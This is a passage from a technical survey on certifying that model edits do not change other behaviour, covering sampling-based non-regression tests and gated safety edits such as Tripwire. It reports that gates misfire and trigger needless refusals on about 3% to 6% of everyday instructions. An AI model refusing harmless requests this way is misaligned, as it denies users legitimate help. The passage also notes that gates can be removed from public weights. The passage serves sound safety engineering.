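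Testing each category separately gives better protection but makes an edit harder to approve. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps the old model unless the new one passes in every category. In one of its experiments, every proposed upgrade failed this test.

Language models also seldom produce a clean sample. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) reran an unedited 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the inputs grouped into different batches, and 0.71% of its multiple-choice answers changed. At that rate, 3,000 tests would show about 21 changes without any edit. In open-ended chat, regrouping changed the substance of 11% to 21% of responses. A developer who wants a limit of 0.1% therefore has to control these numerical effects first.

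Usama and Qadir also separate intended changes from side effects. Before training, the developer declares which inputs an update should affect, and the test counts only changes to other inputs. Certifying that at most 2% of these answers change takes 149 samples with no changed answers if the developer fixes the number in advance, in line with the rule of three. If the developer checks continually and stops as soon as the update passes, a valid test needs more samples, because each check gives a bad update another chance to pass by luck. Their general method needs 451. In a simulation, recomputing an ordinary confidence limit after every five samples wrongly certified 33% of updates that were right at the 2% threshold, instead of the intended 5%.

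No ordinary LoRA update passed this test, even with a limit of 5%. Training Qwen on medical questions with LoRA changed 9.9% of its answers on other subjects. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points, so a benchmark average would not have shown the changes. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on a separate set of prompts reduced the unintended changes to 3.3% or 1.4%, depending on the penalty's strength, and the version with the stronger penalty passed at 5%. No update passed on open-ended chat. The results suggest that 0.1% is an ambitious limit for any fine-tuning, although these were not safety edits.

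If the mix of requests changes later, a weaker limit may still hold. For example, if no kind of input becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, a limit of 0.1% on all outputs becomes 0.3%. There is no limit for kinds of input that the test distribution did not contain.

The certified limits from successive edits also add up. After four consecutive rounds of the penalised updates, Usama and Qadir certified that at most 12.0% of Qwen's answers outside all the declared subjects had changed, while the measured figure was 4.3%.

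### Gated edits

A gated edit leaves the original weights unchanged, so it is not a safety edit in the strict sense. A classifier, called the gate, sends some inputs to a new module and the rest to the original model. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced an early example, SERAC, which keeps a list of edits and estimates whether a new input falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a separate model answers. GRACE, which *HoReN* (2026) describes, puts the gate inside the network. It stores selected activations, each with a small radius, and replaces a new activation only if it falls within one of those radii.

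While the gate is closed, the model performs the same calculation as before the edit, so its output is the same. *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (2026) proves this for a model that gains new kinds of input, such as audio, and notes that exact equality requires the same number format, low-level code and batching of inputs. Training the new module cannot weaken the guarantee, because the original calculation never uses it.

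A gate can protect more than a projector because it can also stay closed for activations outside the preserved subspace. If the gate is set once, before the answer begins, and stays closed, the original model generates the whole answer, so small errors cannot build up as the model processes its own text.

*Tripwire* (2026) uses a gate for safety. It identifies neurons associated with safety and trains a classifier on their activations at the last token of the prompt. If the classifier classifies the request as harmful, Tripwire clamps those neurons to trigger a refusal. Otherwise the unmodified model answers. The gate matters because some of the neurons may also carry useful knowledge, so clamping them all the time would affect harmless requests. The paper also offers a permanent version that writes the change into the model's biases and needs no classifier, but this version loses the exact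 guarantee for harmless requests.

The remaining risk with a gated edit is that the gate makes mistakes. If it opens for a harmless request, the user may get a needless refusal. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a harm detector on seven sets of harmless prompts with four different models. On average, it correctly classified 98.6% to 98.9% of the prompts as harmless, including every prompt in the GSM8K mathematics set. But on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, the figure was only 93.9% to 97.1%, so a gate using this detector would trigger the safety response for about 3% to 6% of those instructions.

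If the gate stays closed for a harmful request, the model answers as it did before the edit. Usama and Qadir tried using a language model to gate their updates. It recognised only 63% to 77% of the inputs the updates were meant to affect, which reduced the intended change by 10% to 25%.

The developer can test a gate with the rule of three. If the gate stays closed for 3,000 random harmless requests, it probably opens for fewer than 0.1% of similar ones. Passing this test is much easier than getting 3,000 identical outputs, because numerical noise can change the gate's decision only when a request is close to the gate's threshold. But anyone who downloads the model can remove the gate, so gates suit models that a company runs on its own servers better than models with public weights.

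### How the methods compare with projection

| Method | What a developer can prove | Main cost | Scale of tests | Effect of new kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input projection | Identical outputs for activations in the preserved subspace, if the null space is exact | Recording activations and giving up some directions for the edit | Safety training of 8-billion-parameter models | Outputs can change in proportion to the uncovered component |
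| Certified region | Average performance above a minimum for every update in the region | A search for the region, and less room to learn | Small image networks and linear classifiers | The minimum may no longer hold |
| SafeAdapt | A safe preferred action in every listed situation | Listing every dangerous situation | Two hidden layers of up to 256 units | None if the list is complete |
| Updates within rounding cells | The released file is exactly recoverable | A separate update file and limited room | 27 billion parameters | None on the file, but behavior has no guarantee |
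| Sampling | A change rate below about 3/n after n clean tests | Running both models on every test input | 72 billion parameters | The limit rises, or disappears for inputs missing from the test |
| Gated edit | Identical outputs whenever the gate is closed | Running a classifier on every request | Any size in principle, since the weights stay the same | The gate may open or close at the wrong time |

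For a hosted model, a gated edit gives the strongest protection of other capabilities, provided the gate can recognise harmful requests. It does not suit a developer who wants to remove knowledge from the weights or release a model that stays safe without extra software. In those cases, projection is more practical than a certified region, which nobody seems to have found for a whole language model.

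Sampling works well alongside projection because it tests the finished model. If the optimiser moved the update out of the null space, or the preservation set omitted a common skill, the sample can include changed outputs that the projection proof does not cover. Projection, in turn, may reduce the number of changed outputs and make the edit more likely to pass the sampling test.
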